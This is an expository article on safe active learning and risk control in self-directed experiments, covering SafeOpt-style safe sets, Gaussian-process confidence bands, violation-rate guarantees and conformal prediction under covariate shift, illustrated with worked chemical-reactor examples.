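# Safe active learning and risk control in self-directed scientific experiments

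## How a learner that picks its own experiments can cause harm and mislead itself

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the data it learns from. In a laboratory, the program uses the results so far to pick the next temperature, dose or protein sequence to test, and a technician or a robot runs the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots run them in a closed loop. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this design to Eve, a drug-screening robot from 2015 that he helped to build.

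Experiments are expensive, and a program that picks them well needs fewer. But an untried experiment can burst a vessel, hurt a patient or use up a scarce sample. The learner also chooses which data it collects, so those data are a biased sample for judging how accurate its predictions are. Safe active learning and risk control are methods that limit the harm, or the error, while the experiments are still running.

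### The query loop

Each experiment that the learner chooses is a query. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the loop in six steps. The laboratory collects a few initial results. The learner fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of experiments not yet run. It then scores the possible queries with a formula called the acquisition rule and picks the one with the highest score. The laboratory runs that experiment, and the learner adds the result to the data and refits the model. The loop stops when the results no longer improve or when they meet a preset target.

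Suppose a learner can set the temperature of a chemical reactor anywhere between 100 and 200 °C. Each query is one batch, which returns a yield and a pressure margin. The margin is the vessel's pressure limit minus the highest pressure during the batch, in bar. It must stay above zero, and a batch where it doesn't is a violation. Hotter batches tend to build up more pressure, but nobody knows in advance how much more. The operators have run a single batch, at 150 °C, which left a margin of 6 bar. That temperature is the seed set, the queries known to be safe before learning starts.

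Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, describe such a margin for real equipment, a high-pressure fluid system. Their safety indicator is z = 1 − exp((ψ − ψ_max)/λ), where ψ is the pressure and ψ_max its limit. The indicator stays near 1 while the pressure is low and reaches zero at the limit, and λ sets how early it begins to fall.

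The acquisition rule depends on the aim. In active learning proper, the aim is an accurate model, here of the yield curve over the whole range from 100 to 200 °C. In Bayesian optimization, the aim is to find the best setting, here the temperature with the highest yield, and the model can be poor everywhere else. *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (Di Fiore, Nardelli and Mainini, 2023) treats the two as one loop with different quantities to minimize, the model's error in active learning and a measure of performance in Bayesian optimization. According to King, Bayesian optimization is the more common choice in self-driving laboratories.

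Bayesian optimization and active learning have different aims, so their results need different checks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that Bayesian optimization can find a good design without mapping the whole range, and that active learning can improve predictions without finding a better design. They would test a recommended optimum with an independent experiment, and an active learner's model on data from the conditions it is meant for. The distinction matters less for safety, because both methods run experiments under conditions nobody has measured.

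### Gaussian processes and the confidence band

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) found only one exception among 110 papers that applied Bayesian optimization to physical machines. For every possible query, a Gaussian process gives a mean μ, which is the best guess of the outcome, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty of that guess. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the outcomes at two settings are correlated. This correlation usually fades as the settings move apart, over a distance called the length scale, so σ is small close to a measured setting and returns to its starting value far away. The learner treats outcomes within the confidence band μ ± βσ as plausible, and a larger β widens the band.

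Suppose the model of the reactor's pressure margin starts with μ = 0 bar and σ = 3 bar at every temperature, its length scale is 20 °C, and measurement noise is negligible. A single batch at 150 °C then gives a measured margin of 6 bar. The correlation between the margin at 150 °C and the margin d degrees away is ρ = exp(−d²/(2 × 20²)). After the measurement, the model's mean at that distance is μ = 6ρ and its standard deviation is σ = 3√(1 − ρ²).

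| Temperature | μ (bar) | σ (bar) | Band with β = 2 (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 160 °C | 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 to 8.1 |
| 170 °C | 3.6 | 2.4 | −1.1 to 8.4 |
| 200 °C | 0.3 | 3.0 | −5.7 to 6.3 |

The lower end of the band stays above zero from about 133 to 167 °C. Those temperatures form the safe set, the queries that the current model certifies as staying within the limit. If the learner then runs a batch at 165 °C and finds a margin of 3.5 bar, the band at 170 °C narrows to 1.5–3.3 bar, so 170 °C joins the safe set. Safe-set algorithms, some of which come with proofs, expand the certified region in this way.

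The certificate depends heavily on parameters that someone has to choose. With β = 3, the first safe set runs only from 138 to 162 °C, while with β = 2 and a length scale of 30 °C, it runs from 125 to 175 °C for the same reactor. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often voids the theoretical guarantee but may still produce cautious behaviour.

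### Why informative queries are risky

An active learner estimating a yield curve commonly picks the query with the largest σ, where it can predict the outcome least well. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, illustrate how this rule drives measurements to the boundary of the allowed range. They also note that σ depends only on where the past queries lie, not on their results. So if the models of the yield and the margin have the same length scale, their uncertainties peak at the same temperatures, and the batch that would add most to the yield curve is also the one whose safety is least certain. With different length scales the match is looser, but both uncertainties still grow with distance from the data.

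In the reactor, σ is equally large at 100 and 200 °C, the two ends of the range, and smaller everywhere between them. At 200 °C the model predicts a margin of 0.3 bar with a standard deviation of 3 bar, so the probability of a violation is 46%. A Bayesian optimizer also tends to favor uncertain conditions, because its acquisition rule rewards uncertainty as well as a high predicted yield.

Confining the learner to the safe set rules out the worst queries, but the learner still keeps choosing ones that only just pass, because σ within the set is largest at the edge. With β = 2, the true margin has a 2.3% probability of lying below the band, and a query at the edge has nearly that probability of being unsafe. Zimmer and colleagues note that exploration required to be 100% safe would never leave the initial safe area, while exploration with no regard for safety would produce many violations.

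### Why self-chosen data mislead

Queries that the learner picks for itself may be unsafe more than 2.3% of the time, because that figure assumes a query drawn independently of the model's errors, and the acquisition rule doesn't draw queries that way. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer give this warning about their own experiments, in which they certified each query at a level of 97.7%. In their tests, the share of safe queries still stayed above 95%.

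Part of the trouble is that a learner that picks settings by their estimated margins tends to pick ones whose margins it has overestimated. If twenty settings all have a true margin of −0.5 bar, and the estimates err independently with a standard deviation of 1 bar, the estimate for a setting picked at random averages −0.5 bar, but the highest of the twenty estimates averages about +1.4 bar. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that choosing the boldest candidate that still looks safe likewise favours estimates that understate the true risk.

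The learner also changes where it samples as results come in. If its first twenty batches lie around 150 °C, its average error on them is a poor guide to its error at 190 °C, where the next results may send it. Statisticians call this feedback covariate shift, in which earlier data change which queries the learner makes while the link from temperature to outcome stays fixed. Standard conformal prediction, a way of putting reliable intervals around predictions, assumes exchangeability, meaning that the data are equally probable in any order. A learner that chooses queries based on its earlier results breaks that assumption. Prinster and colleagues observe that, although the outcome of a query can't be known in advance, the changes in the learner's probabilities of choosing each query are known, so the learner can correct for that part of the shift.

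Failed experiments can also leave gaps in the data. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, describe cases in which an unsafe query destroys the measurement, so the learner finds out that it crossed the limit but not by how much. If the reactor's relief valve opens and spoils the batch, there may be no yield to record. If the learner leaves such batches out, it fits its model only to the ones that weren't spoiled.

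Harm and faulty error estimates can occur separately. A reactor can exceed its limit even when the confidence band is perfectly calibrated, because the band still allows a 2.3% chance of that happening. A learner that tests protein sequences in a dish may hurt nobody and still report errors that are far too small. The two problems are linked when the learner uses a confidence band to define its safe set, because a band that is too narrow can lead it to exceed the limit.

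### When the limit applies

Much work on optimization under limits does not try to prevent violations during the search. Stenger and colleagues distinguish constrained optimization, in which only the final answer must respect the limit, from safe optimization, in which every query must. A constrained optimizer could run the reactor above its pressure limit many times, as long as the temperature it finally recommended kept the pressure below the limit. This is reasonable in a simulation, but it would be reckless to run a real reactor this way.

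Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between feasibility limits and safety limits. Breaking a feasibility limit makes a solution useless but has no serious consequences, as when a batch comes out too impure to sell. Breaking a safety limit damages equipment or injures someone. A query can satisfy either limit while breaking the other. For example, a dangerously hot reactor may still produce a very pure batch. If a formula gives the limit in advance, the learner can rule out queries that would break it. The problem is harder when the learner can find the limit only by experiment.

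### Three kinds of promise

No method can promise certainty about untested queries without strong assumptions, so the literature offers promises of different strengths.

The strictest common guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no query in the whole run violates the limit. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), δ is the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state, and the proof derives β from δ and an assumed bound on how irregular the safety function is. Zimmer and colleagues get a similar guarantee by holding the risk of each of N planned queries to δ/N, so that the risks sum to at most δ. For fifty batches and δ = 5%, each batch may carry a risk of 0.1%, which requires β of about 3.1. With β = 2, fifty batches at the edge of the safe set would cause about one violation on average. This guarantee depends on the model's σ,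 which the theorem assumes is right.

A guarantee that limits the chance of any violation during a whole run to δ suits harms that nobody would accept even once, such as a burst vessel or a serious injury to a patient. The limit δ still needs care, because it covers only one run. If a laboratory makes twenty independent runs, each with the full 5% risk that δ = 0.05 allows, the chance of at least one violation is 64%.

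Other methods limit an average. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) keeps the violation rate, the fraction of queries in a run that break the limit, at or below a chosen α. When measurements of the limit are noisy, this guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. It needs no assumption about the shape of the safety function, but in exchange α must be greater than zero. Prinster and colleagues instead bound an expected loss, where the loss might be 1 for a protein that cells cannot produce and 0 for any other. In both cases α is the user's risk tolerance. Limiting an average suits small harms that recur and don't build on one another, such as wasted assays or failed syntheses. Zhang and colleagues give drug trials as a motivating example, with side effects as the violations. A tolerated rate is defensible there for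 side effects as mild as headaches but hardly for deaths.

Optimization with a fixed budget of failures lies between constrained and safe optimization. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) allows at most B violations in a run, and the learner takes more or less risk depending on how many it has left. In their example of an industrial drill, a few bad settings may break drill bits, but the learner finds a faster way to drill. A learner allowed no failures would expand slowly outwards from its seed set and could miss a better safe region on the far side of an unsafe one. A failure budget suits losses that people can count and replace. Marco and colleagues exclude autonomous driving, where one failure could kill someone.

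An average violation rate reveals little about the risk of a single catastrophe. A rate of 5% over 100 batches permits five violations, and it counts an overshoot of 0.1 bar the same as a burst vessel. The violations can also happen at any time, and if the first batch bursts the reactor, no safe batches follow to bring the average down. Assigning a larger loss to worse events helps, but it can still leave a large risk. Suppose a burst counts as a loss of 100, every other batch counts as 0, and the target for average loss is α = 0.05. A burst probability of 1 in 2,000 per batch meets that target exactly, yet the chance of at least one burst in 1,000 batches is 39%.

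## Theorems that keep every query inside a certified safe region

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proved a safety guarantee that covers every query in a run of SafeOpt, a Bayesian optimizer on which most later methods build. SafeOpt relies on similar settings giving similar outcomes. If one setting is safe by a wide margin, its close neighbours must be safe too, so SafeOpt can move outwards from the seed set in small steps.

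The original SafeOpt handles a single function f, which the learner tries to maximize and must never let fall below a threshold h. In one of Sui and colleagues' applications, electrical stimulation after spinal cord injury, f is the response of a leg muscle, and settings with a weak response are often painful. A reactor needs two functions, the yield and the pressure margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues later extended SafeOpt to that case with much the same steps.

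### One round of SafeOpt

The operators supply a seed set of at least one setting. After every result, SafeOpt refits its Gaussian process and computes a lower bound ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x) for each setting x on a finite list. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, SafeOpt keeps it. The interval between a setting's bounds therefore never widens, and a setting that has entered the safe set never leaves it.

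The safe set grows by a worst-case calculation. Let L be the Lipschitz constant, the most that f can change per unit of distance, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two settings. A new setting x′ enters the safe set if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

for some x that is already in the set. The left side is the value f would have at x′ if it started at its lower bound at x and fell as steeply as L allows the whole way.

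SafeOpt then identifies two kinds of safe settings worth measuring, expanders and maximizers. Expanders are safe settings whose results might enlarge the safe set. A safe setting x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set, so a result at the top of x's band would certify x′ as safe. Maximizers are safe settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. SafeOpt measures the expander or maximizer with the widest band.

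A simpler rule would run whichever safe setting has the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues tried it and found that it sometimes gets stuck at a local optimum. It skips settings at the boundary that look poor, even when reaching a better region requires measuring them.

### The safe set of a reactor, step by step

A second reactor runs at lower temperatures than the one described earlier. Its pressure margin changes by at most L = 0.2 bar per °C and must not fall below h = 0. At 60 °C the lower bound on the margin is 2 bar. Even if the margin fell at the steepest possible rate, the temperature would have to rise by 2/0.2 = 10 °C before the margin reached zero, so SafeOpt certifies every temperature up to 70 °C.

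The band is usually widest at the edge of the safe set, so the next batch runs at 70 °C. It gives a margin of 1.1 bar, and the model's standard deviation there is now σ = 0.1 bar. With β = 3, the lower bound is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 bar. This allows another 0.8/0.2 = 4 °C, so the safe set extends to 74 °C.

If the true margin falls by 0.1 bar per °C from there, and σ is 0.1 bar after each batch, the run continues as follows.

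| Batch at | Margin (bar) | Lower bound (bar) | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 74 °C |
| 74 °C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 76 °C |
| 76 °C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 77 °C |
| 77 °C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 77.5 °C |

Each step is half as long as the one before, so the temperature approaches a limit of 78 °C. At that limit the true margin is 0.3 bar, equal to the width βσ that the learner subtracts for uncertainty. The reactor is actually safe up to 81 °C. To get closer to that temperature, the operators would have to repeat batches. About four batches at each temperature would halve σ and move the limit to 79.5 °C.

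The choice of L matters as much as the measurements. With L = 0.4, the batch at 70 °C would certify temperatures only up to 72 °C. An L that is too small is worse, because SafeOpt can then certify unsafe temperatures. If a side reaction starts at 70 °C and the margin actually falls by 0.5 bar per °C, the margin at 74 °C is −0.9 bar, even though SafeOpt has certified that temperature as safe.

### The theorem and its assumptions

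Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every SafeOpt query satisfies f ≥ h and, after enough rounds, the setting with the highest lower bound on f is at most ε worse than the best reachable one. A setting is reachable if a learner that knew f to within ε could use the safe-set rule to certify it, step by step from the seed set.

The proof of safety is short. Suppose every confidence band contains the true value, for every setting in every round. The settings in the seed set are safe by assumption. If x is in the safe set, f(x) is at least ℓ(x), so f(x′) is at least ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′), and the rule admits x′ only if this bound is at least h. Every setting that enters the set is therefore safe, and SafeOpt never runs a setting outside it. A violation can happen only if some band does not contain the true value, and β must be large enough to keep the probability of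 that below δ.

In the 2015 proof, the number that multiplies σ is the square root of 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the round. Later papers use a much tighter result, which Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, give it as

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Here δ is again the accepted probability of failure. Large measurement errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The term γ is the maximum information gain, the largest reduction in uncertainty about f that the queries made so far could have achieved with the best placement. It grows with the number of queries, and faster when there are more dials. For the common squared exponential kernel with d dials, it grows roughly like (log n)^(d + 1), where n is the number of queries.

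B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how irregular f is relative to the kernel. A function that rises and falls over distances much shorter than the kernel's length scale has a large norm. B also limits how steep f can be, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) note in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. The earlier reactor's kernel had a standard deviation of 3 bar and a length scale of 20 °C, so the slope cannot exceed 3B/20 bar per °C, and B = 2 implies L = 0.3.

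If everything is measured in units of the noise, so that R = 1, and B = 2, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the newer formula gives β = 2 + √18, or about 6.2. The 2015 formula, in which B bounds the square of the norm and is therefore 4, gives a multiplier of about 700 in round 50. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises β only to 7.1 in the newer formula. Increasing B has more effect, because each unit added to B adds one unit to β. In the second reactor, using β = 6.2 instead of 3 would lower the bound at 70 °C to 0.48 bar and reduce the highest certified temperature from 74 °C to 72.4 °C.

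The theorem needs all of the following to be true.

| Assumption | Meaning for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Seed set | The operators name at least one temperature, and every temperature they name really is safe. |
| Lipschitz constant | The margin never changes by more than L bar per °C. |
| Norm bound | The margin's RKHS norm, under a kernel fixed before the run, is at most B. |
| Noise bound | The sensor's errors average zero whatever happened before, and R limits their size. |
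| Fixed function | A temperature gives the same true margin at the end of the run as at the start. |
| Finite list | The learner chooses among a finite number of temperatures. |

Some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others. Operators usually know a safe temperature and can test a sensor. The assumption that the function stays fixed is doubtful if deposits build up in the vessel or a patient recovers during treatment. The norm bound is the hardest to check, since nobody can compute the norm of a function they have not yet measured. Even Turchetta and colleagues set β = 3 in their experiments instead of using their own formula.

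The guarantee of finding a good setting is much weaker in practice than the guarantee of safety, which holds from the first query. In the newer version of the proof, the number of rounds t must satisfy t/(β²γ) ≥ C(n + 1)/ε², where n is the number of reachable settings and C is about 11.5 when the noise has standard deviation 1. With 20 reachable temperatures, an ε equal to the noise standard deviation and the values above, this requires about 47,000 batches, even if γ stayed at 5. Sui and colleagues ran their simulations for 100 rounds.

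### Safe active learning with a probability threshold

Active learning that aims for an accurate model doesn't need to search for maximizers. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for this case, designed with combustion engines and gas turbines in mind. It uses one Gaussian process to model the quantity of interest and another to model safety. Among the queries whose modelled probability of safety passes a threshold, the learner runs the one with the highest entropy. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on σ and increases with it, so this is the query with the largest σ that the threshold allows.

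With a single safety measurement z that must stay above zero, the probability of safety is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the earlier reactor, after its one batch at 150 °C, this probability is 93% at 170 °C. A threshold of 97.7% requires μ/σ to be at least 2. This is the same test as a band with β = 2, so the safe set again runs from 133 to 167 °C, and the learner would run its next batch at one of those two temperatures. The rule needs no Lipschitz constant because safety is determined from the band alone.

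In *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System*, Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues describe the original safety model as a classifier that learns from safe or unsafe labels and, in some regions, from a number that grades how safe a point is. The original method assumes that users know both models' length scales and noise levels in advance. Schillinger and colleagues instead estimate them during the run, which is risky because too long a length scale makes the safe region look larger than it is. They therefore fix the safety model's length scale at a quarter of the input range for the first five steps, and cap it at a quarter until they have ten points and at half until they have twenty.

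They also replace the classifier with an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to the pressure. Zimmer, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning how to safely explore dynamic systems*, also prefer this because the model accounts for the distance to the limit and approaches it slowly. They would set the threshold according to the possible harm, close to 1 for an explosion and lower for an unwanted shutdown.

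Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer warn that a threshold of 97.7% need not hold for queries that the learner selects. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recipes, 900 have a safety margin just below zero and 100 have a comfortable one. A model gives each recipe a lower bound, which has a 2.3% chance of lying above the true margin, and a recipe passes if its bound is above zero. About 21 of the unsafe recipes then pass by mistake. If 60 of the safe ones also pass, the learner chooses from 81 recipes, and about a quarter of those are unsafe, even though the bounds are correct for 97.7% of all recipes.

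A perfect Bayesian model would avoid this problem. Its prior would reflect that 90% of recipes are unsafe, so its probabilities would be right for every recipe, however the learner chose it. The theorem of Zimmer and colleagues, which divides δ among N planned queries, depends on a model of this kind. It assumes that, for every ν, the true safety value lies within ν standard deviations of the mean exactly as often as a normal distribution implies. This is a strong assumption for a model fitted to a handful of points. SafeOpt's theorem does not need this calibration. Its β is large enough that all the bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ, and when they do, the acquisition rule has no false bound to pick.

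Many machines cannot jump from one setting to another, as an engine cannot jump between speeds, so the settings in between must be safe too. Schillinger and colleagues return to a known safe point between measurements and check several waypoints on the route to the next measurement. Zimmer and colleagues plan whole ramps and require the probability that every point on a ramp is safe to exceed 1 − α, where α is the risk allotted to that ramp.

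### Spending fewer queries on the boundary

Mapping the safe set uses up experiments, and later algorithms differ mainly in how they choose those experiments. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, which divides the run into two stages. The first stage tests only expanders, always choosing the most uncertain one, until the bands of all expanders are narrower than ε. The second stage uses an ordinary optimizer to search for the best setting inside the certified region, without trying to expand it. StageOpt uses the same safe-set rule as SafeOpt.

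The split helps when the objective and the limit have different units. The two-function version of SafeOpt decides what to run next by comparing the widths of the yield and pressure bands. If the operators switched from bar to pascals, the pressure band would become 100,000 times wider and SafeOpt might choose a different batch. StageOpt never compares the two widths. Its first stage does not need the objective, so a physician could begin by asking a patient only whether each stimulus is comfortable. Sui and colleagues had this use in mind when they tested StageOpt in a clinic.

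StageOpt still tries to map the whole reachable region, including parts that the optimizer would never query. Turchetta and colleagues avoid this with GoOSE, an add-on that makes any existing learner safe. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of settings that lower bounds certify as safe, and an optimistic set of settings that could still be safe if the upper bounds are right. The existing learner proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the setting is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE lets the learner run it. Otherwise, GoOSE runs safe queries that could help certify that setting, until the proposal either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the learner has to propose another setting.

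In the second reactor, with the safe set extending to 74 °C, a proposal of 65 °C would run immediately, without any expansion queries. A proposal of 76 °C would first require a batch at 74 °C, whose lower bound of 0.4 bar certifies 76 °C. GoOSE chooses the most helpful safe query by ranking the uncertain settings with a heuristic, such as their distance from the proposal along a path of possibly safe settings. The safety proof holds for any heuristic, though a poor one wastes queries. In the worst case GoOSE has to map the whole reachable region, and its bound on the number of queries has the same form as SafeOpt's.

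GoOSE also covers systems in which one choice limits the next. The user provides a graph of the allowed moves, and GoOSE certifies a state only if the learner can safely reach it and return from it. For example, it would not certify the bottom of a crater if a rover had no safe way out, even if the bottom itself were safe.

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, choose queries by how much they would reveal about safety at other settings. For each pair of settings, x inside the safe set and z anywhere, their algorithm calculates how much a measurement at x would reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe, averaged over the possible results. It runs the x from the pair with the largest reduction. In the earlier reactor, the safety of 200 °C is much more uncertain than that of 170 °C, but a batch at 165 °C is more strongly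 correlated with one at 170 °C. The criterion accounts for both uncertainty and correlation, whereas a rule based on σ at x ignores settings outside the safe set.

This method needs neither a Lipschitz constant L nor a finite list of settings. Sui and colleagues had already noted that SafeOpt can also work without L, by certifying any setting whose lower bound is at least h. Without L, however, it is hard to say in advance which settings a learner should eventually reach, because that depends on how the Gaussian process extrapolates from noisy data. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it shrinks towards zero, but they do not prove that the learner finds every setting that SafeOpt's rule could reach.

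### When turning one dial down is always safer

Some experiments have a variable that can be lowered to make them safer. Losalka and Scarlett give the example of a drug trial, where they assume that toxicity never decreases as the dose s increases and that s = 0 is safe for every type of patient. For each type of patient, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest dose at which the upper bound on toxicity equals the limit. Among those doses, it tests the one whose toxicity is most uncertain.

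Raising the dose expands the safe set automatically, so the algorithm does not have to search for expanders. Every safe dose is also reachable. If a dose is safe for some type of patient, all lower doses are safe for that type too, so an unbroken safe path leads up to it from zero, where the learner starts.

M-SafeUCB's guarantee also doesn't depend on the number of settings. SafeOpt's bound on the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable settings. Going from ten to twenty positions on each of four dials raises the number of settings from 10,000 to 160,000, which makes the bound at least 16 times as large if the same share of settings is reachable. For M-SafeUCB, the error in the estimated boundary shrinks roughly as γ/√T after T rounds, however fine the grid.

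If toxicity fell somewhere as the dose rose, M-SafeUCB's queries would still be safe, provided that the confidence bounds held and s = 0 was safe. When the upper bound on a dose's toxicity equals the limit, its toxicity cannot exceed the limit, whatever happens at lower doses. But the algorithm's final map could be wrong, because it declares every dose below the highest certified one safe.

### What a safe learner cannot reach

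Without a seed set, a learner cannot certify even its first query. Suppose the only information available is L = 0.2 bar per °C. The margin could still be −1 bar at every temperature, because a constant function satisfies any Lipschitz constant, and then any first query would be a violation. A Gaussian process with mean zero does not solve this problem. Before the first batch, the earlier reactor's confidence band ran from −6 to 6 bar at every temperature, so its safe set was empty.

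Laboratories and hospitals can often take the seed set from an established procedure. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) uses SafeOpt's seed set, expanders and maximizers but limits the rate of violations instead of forbidding them. A violation occurs when a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a fixed amount, so the standard treatment is safe by definition.

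A learner can never safely leave its seed set if the function can do anything between measurements. Two reactors could have the same margin at every temperature the learner has measured, while only one is safe at 74 °C, which it has not measured. Both reactors have produced the same data, so a learner that would run 74 °C in the safe reactor would also run it in the unsafe one. To guarantee safety in both, it must never run 74 °C, or do so with probability at most δ. The same argument applies to every other unmeasured temperature.

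A Lipschitz constant excludes some of these pairs of reactors. If the margin at 70 °C is at least 0.8 bar and L = 0.2 bar per °C, every possible reactor is safe at 74 °C. But a reactor whose margin is 0.8 bar at 70 °C and falls by 0.2 bar per °C has a margin of −0.2 bar at 75 °C. A learner that knows only lower bounds and L cannot certify more than SafeOpt's rule does.

The same rule prevents SafeOpt from crossing an unsafe gap. Suppose the reactor is safe from 60 to 81 °C, unsafe from 81 to 95 °C and safe again from 95 to 110 °C. When SafeOpt uses a safe temperature x to certify x′, every temperature between them is closer to x than x′ is, so the same calculation certifies them too. Each step therefore covers an unbroken stretch of safe temperatures, and a chain of steps from 60 °C can never get past 81 °C. If the best yield is at 100 °C, SafeOpt will not find it, which is why the theorem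 guarantees only the best reachable setting.

A learner needs extra knowledge to cross the gap, and the simplest kind is a second seed on the far side. A kernel that correlates distant settings can also help a learner that certifies settings by their own lower bounds. For example, if the margin is known to be a straight line or a low-order polynomial, repeated measurements in the seed set may determine it everywhere. Losalka and Scarlett discuss an analysis of this kind by Amani and colleagues (2021), which needs careful assumptions about the seed set. With robots, a backup controller can take over when a violation is imminent, and the GoSafe algorithm uses such interventions. Losalka and Scarlett note that this may be impossible with a drug, because nobody can take back a dose that a patient has already received.

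## Theorems that keep error estimates valid on self-chosen data

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on a bound on the RKHS norm, which nobody can check before measuring the function. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, puts intervals around predictions without needing this bound. The model can be a Gaussian process, a neural network or a rough guess, and the intervals will contain the true outcome at the specified rate. However, the standard version assumes exchangeable data, and an active learner's data are not exchangeable. Since 2019, a series of theorems has replaced that assumption with knowledge of the probabilities with which the laboratory's own software chooses queries, which the laboratory can obtain.

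### Intervals from ranked errors

Suppose the laboratory has trained a model of the reactor's yield and then runs nine more batches at random temperatures to calibrate it. Each batch gets a score that measures the prediction error, commonly the absolute difference between the measured and predicted yields. The nine scores, in percentage points and sorted, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.6.

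The laboratory draws a tenth temperature in the same random way. If the ten batches are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. In that case it is at most 2.4, the eighth-smallest calibration score. If the model predicts a yield of 62%, the interval from 59.6% to 64.4% therefore contains the true yield with 80% probability.

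The general rule adds an infinite score to the list, to stand for the unseen error, and takes the 1 − α quantile of the longer list. When data are scarce, this can make the interval infinite. For example, the largest of nine scores covers the new error only 90% of the time, so nine scores give an infinite 95% interval. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration batches. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the bounds for n calibration points. Coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

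Coverage here is an average over all the calibration sets and new queries the laboratory might have drawn, so an 80% interval could cover 99% of outcomes in the cool half of the temperature range and 61% in the hot half.

This version, split conformal prediction, needs separate batches for training and calibration. Full conformal prediction uses every batch for both. For each candidate yield for the new batch, it adds the candidate to the data as if it were real, refits the model and keeps the candidate if its score is not unusually large. Full conformal prediction needs fewer experiments than the split version but much more computation.

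### What goes wrong when the learner picks the query

An active learner chooses the tenth temperature differently from the way the laboratory drew the other nine. It picks the temperature where the model is most uncertain, and errors there tend to be larger. If errors are normally distributed and typically three times as large at the chosen temperature as in the calibration batches, an interval built to cover 80% of outcomes covers only 33%.

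The choice of the new query also depends on the calibration results, so the query comes from a different distribution than the earlier ones and is not independent of them. The first correction addressed only the change in distribution.

### Weights for a fixed shift

Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the new query comes from a different distribution than the earlier queries, fixed before anyone sees the data, but that the outcome depends on the query in the same way. They weight each calibration score by the likelihood ratio w(x), the density of its query x under the new distribution divided by the density under the old one. Scores from queries that are more likely under the new distribution than the old one therefore count for more.

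In the reactor, suppose the calibration temperatures were uniform between 100 and 200 °C, and the next temperature has a 75% chance of falling in the hot half of that range. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 in the hot half and 0.5 in the cool half. If four of the nine calibration batches were hot and the new query is hot too, the ratios sum to 10, so the normalized weight is 0.15 for each hot batch and the new query, and 0.05 for each cool batch.

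| Error (points) | Half of the range | Share of the weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | cool | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | cool | 5% | 10% |
| 0.8 | cool | 5% | 15% |
| 1.0 | cool | 5% | 20% |
| 1.2 | hot | 15% | 35% |
| 1.5 | cool | 5% | 40% |
| 1.9 | hot | 15% | 55% |
| 2.4 | hot | 15% | 70% |
| 3.6 | hot | 15% | 85% |
| ∞ (new query) | hot | 15% | 100% |

The running total first reaches 80% at an error of 3.6, so the interval widens from ±2.4 to ±3.6 points. A 90% interval would be infinite, because the new query alone holds 15% of the weight. Uneven weights also make the data less informative. By a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is about seven for the nine batches.

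Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, with a shift they created and a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. With the correct weights, coverage under the shift rose to 90.8%.

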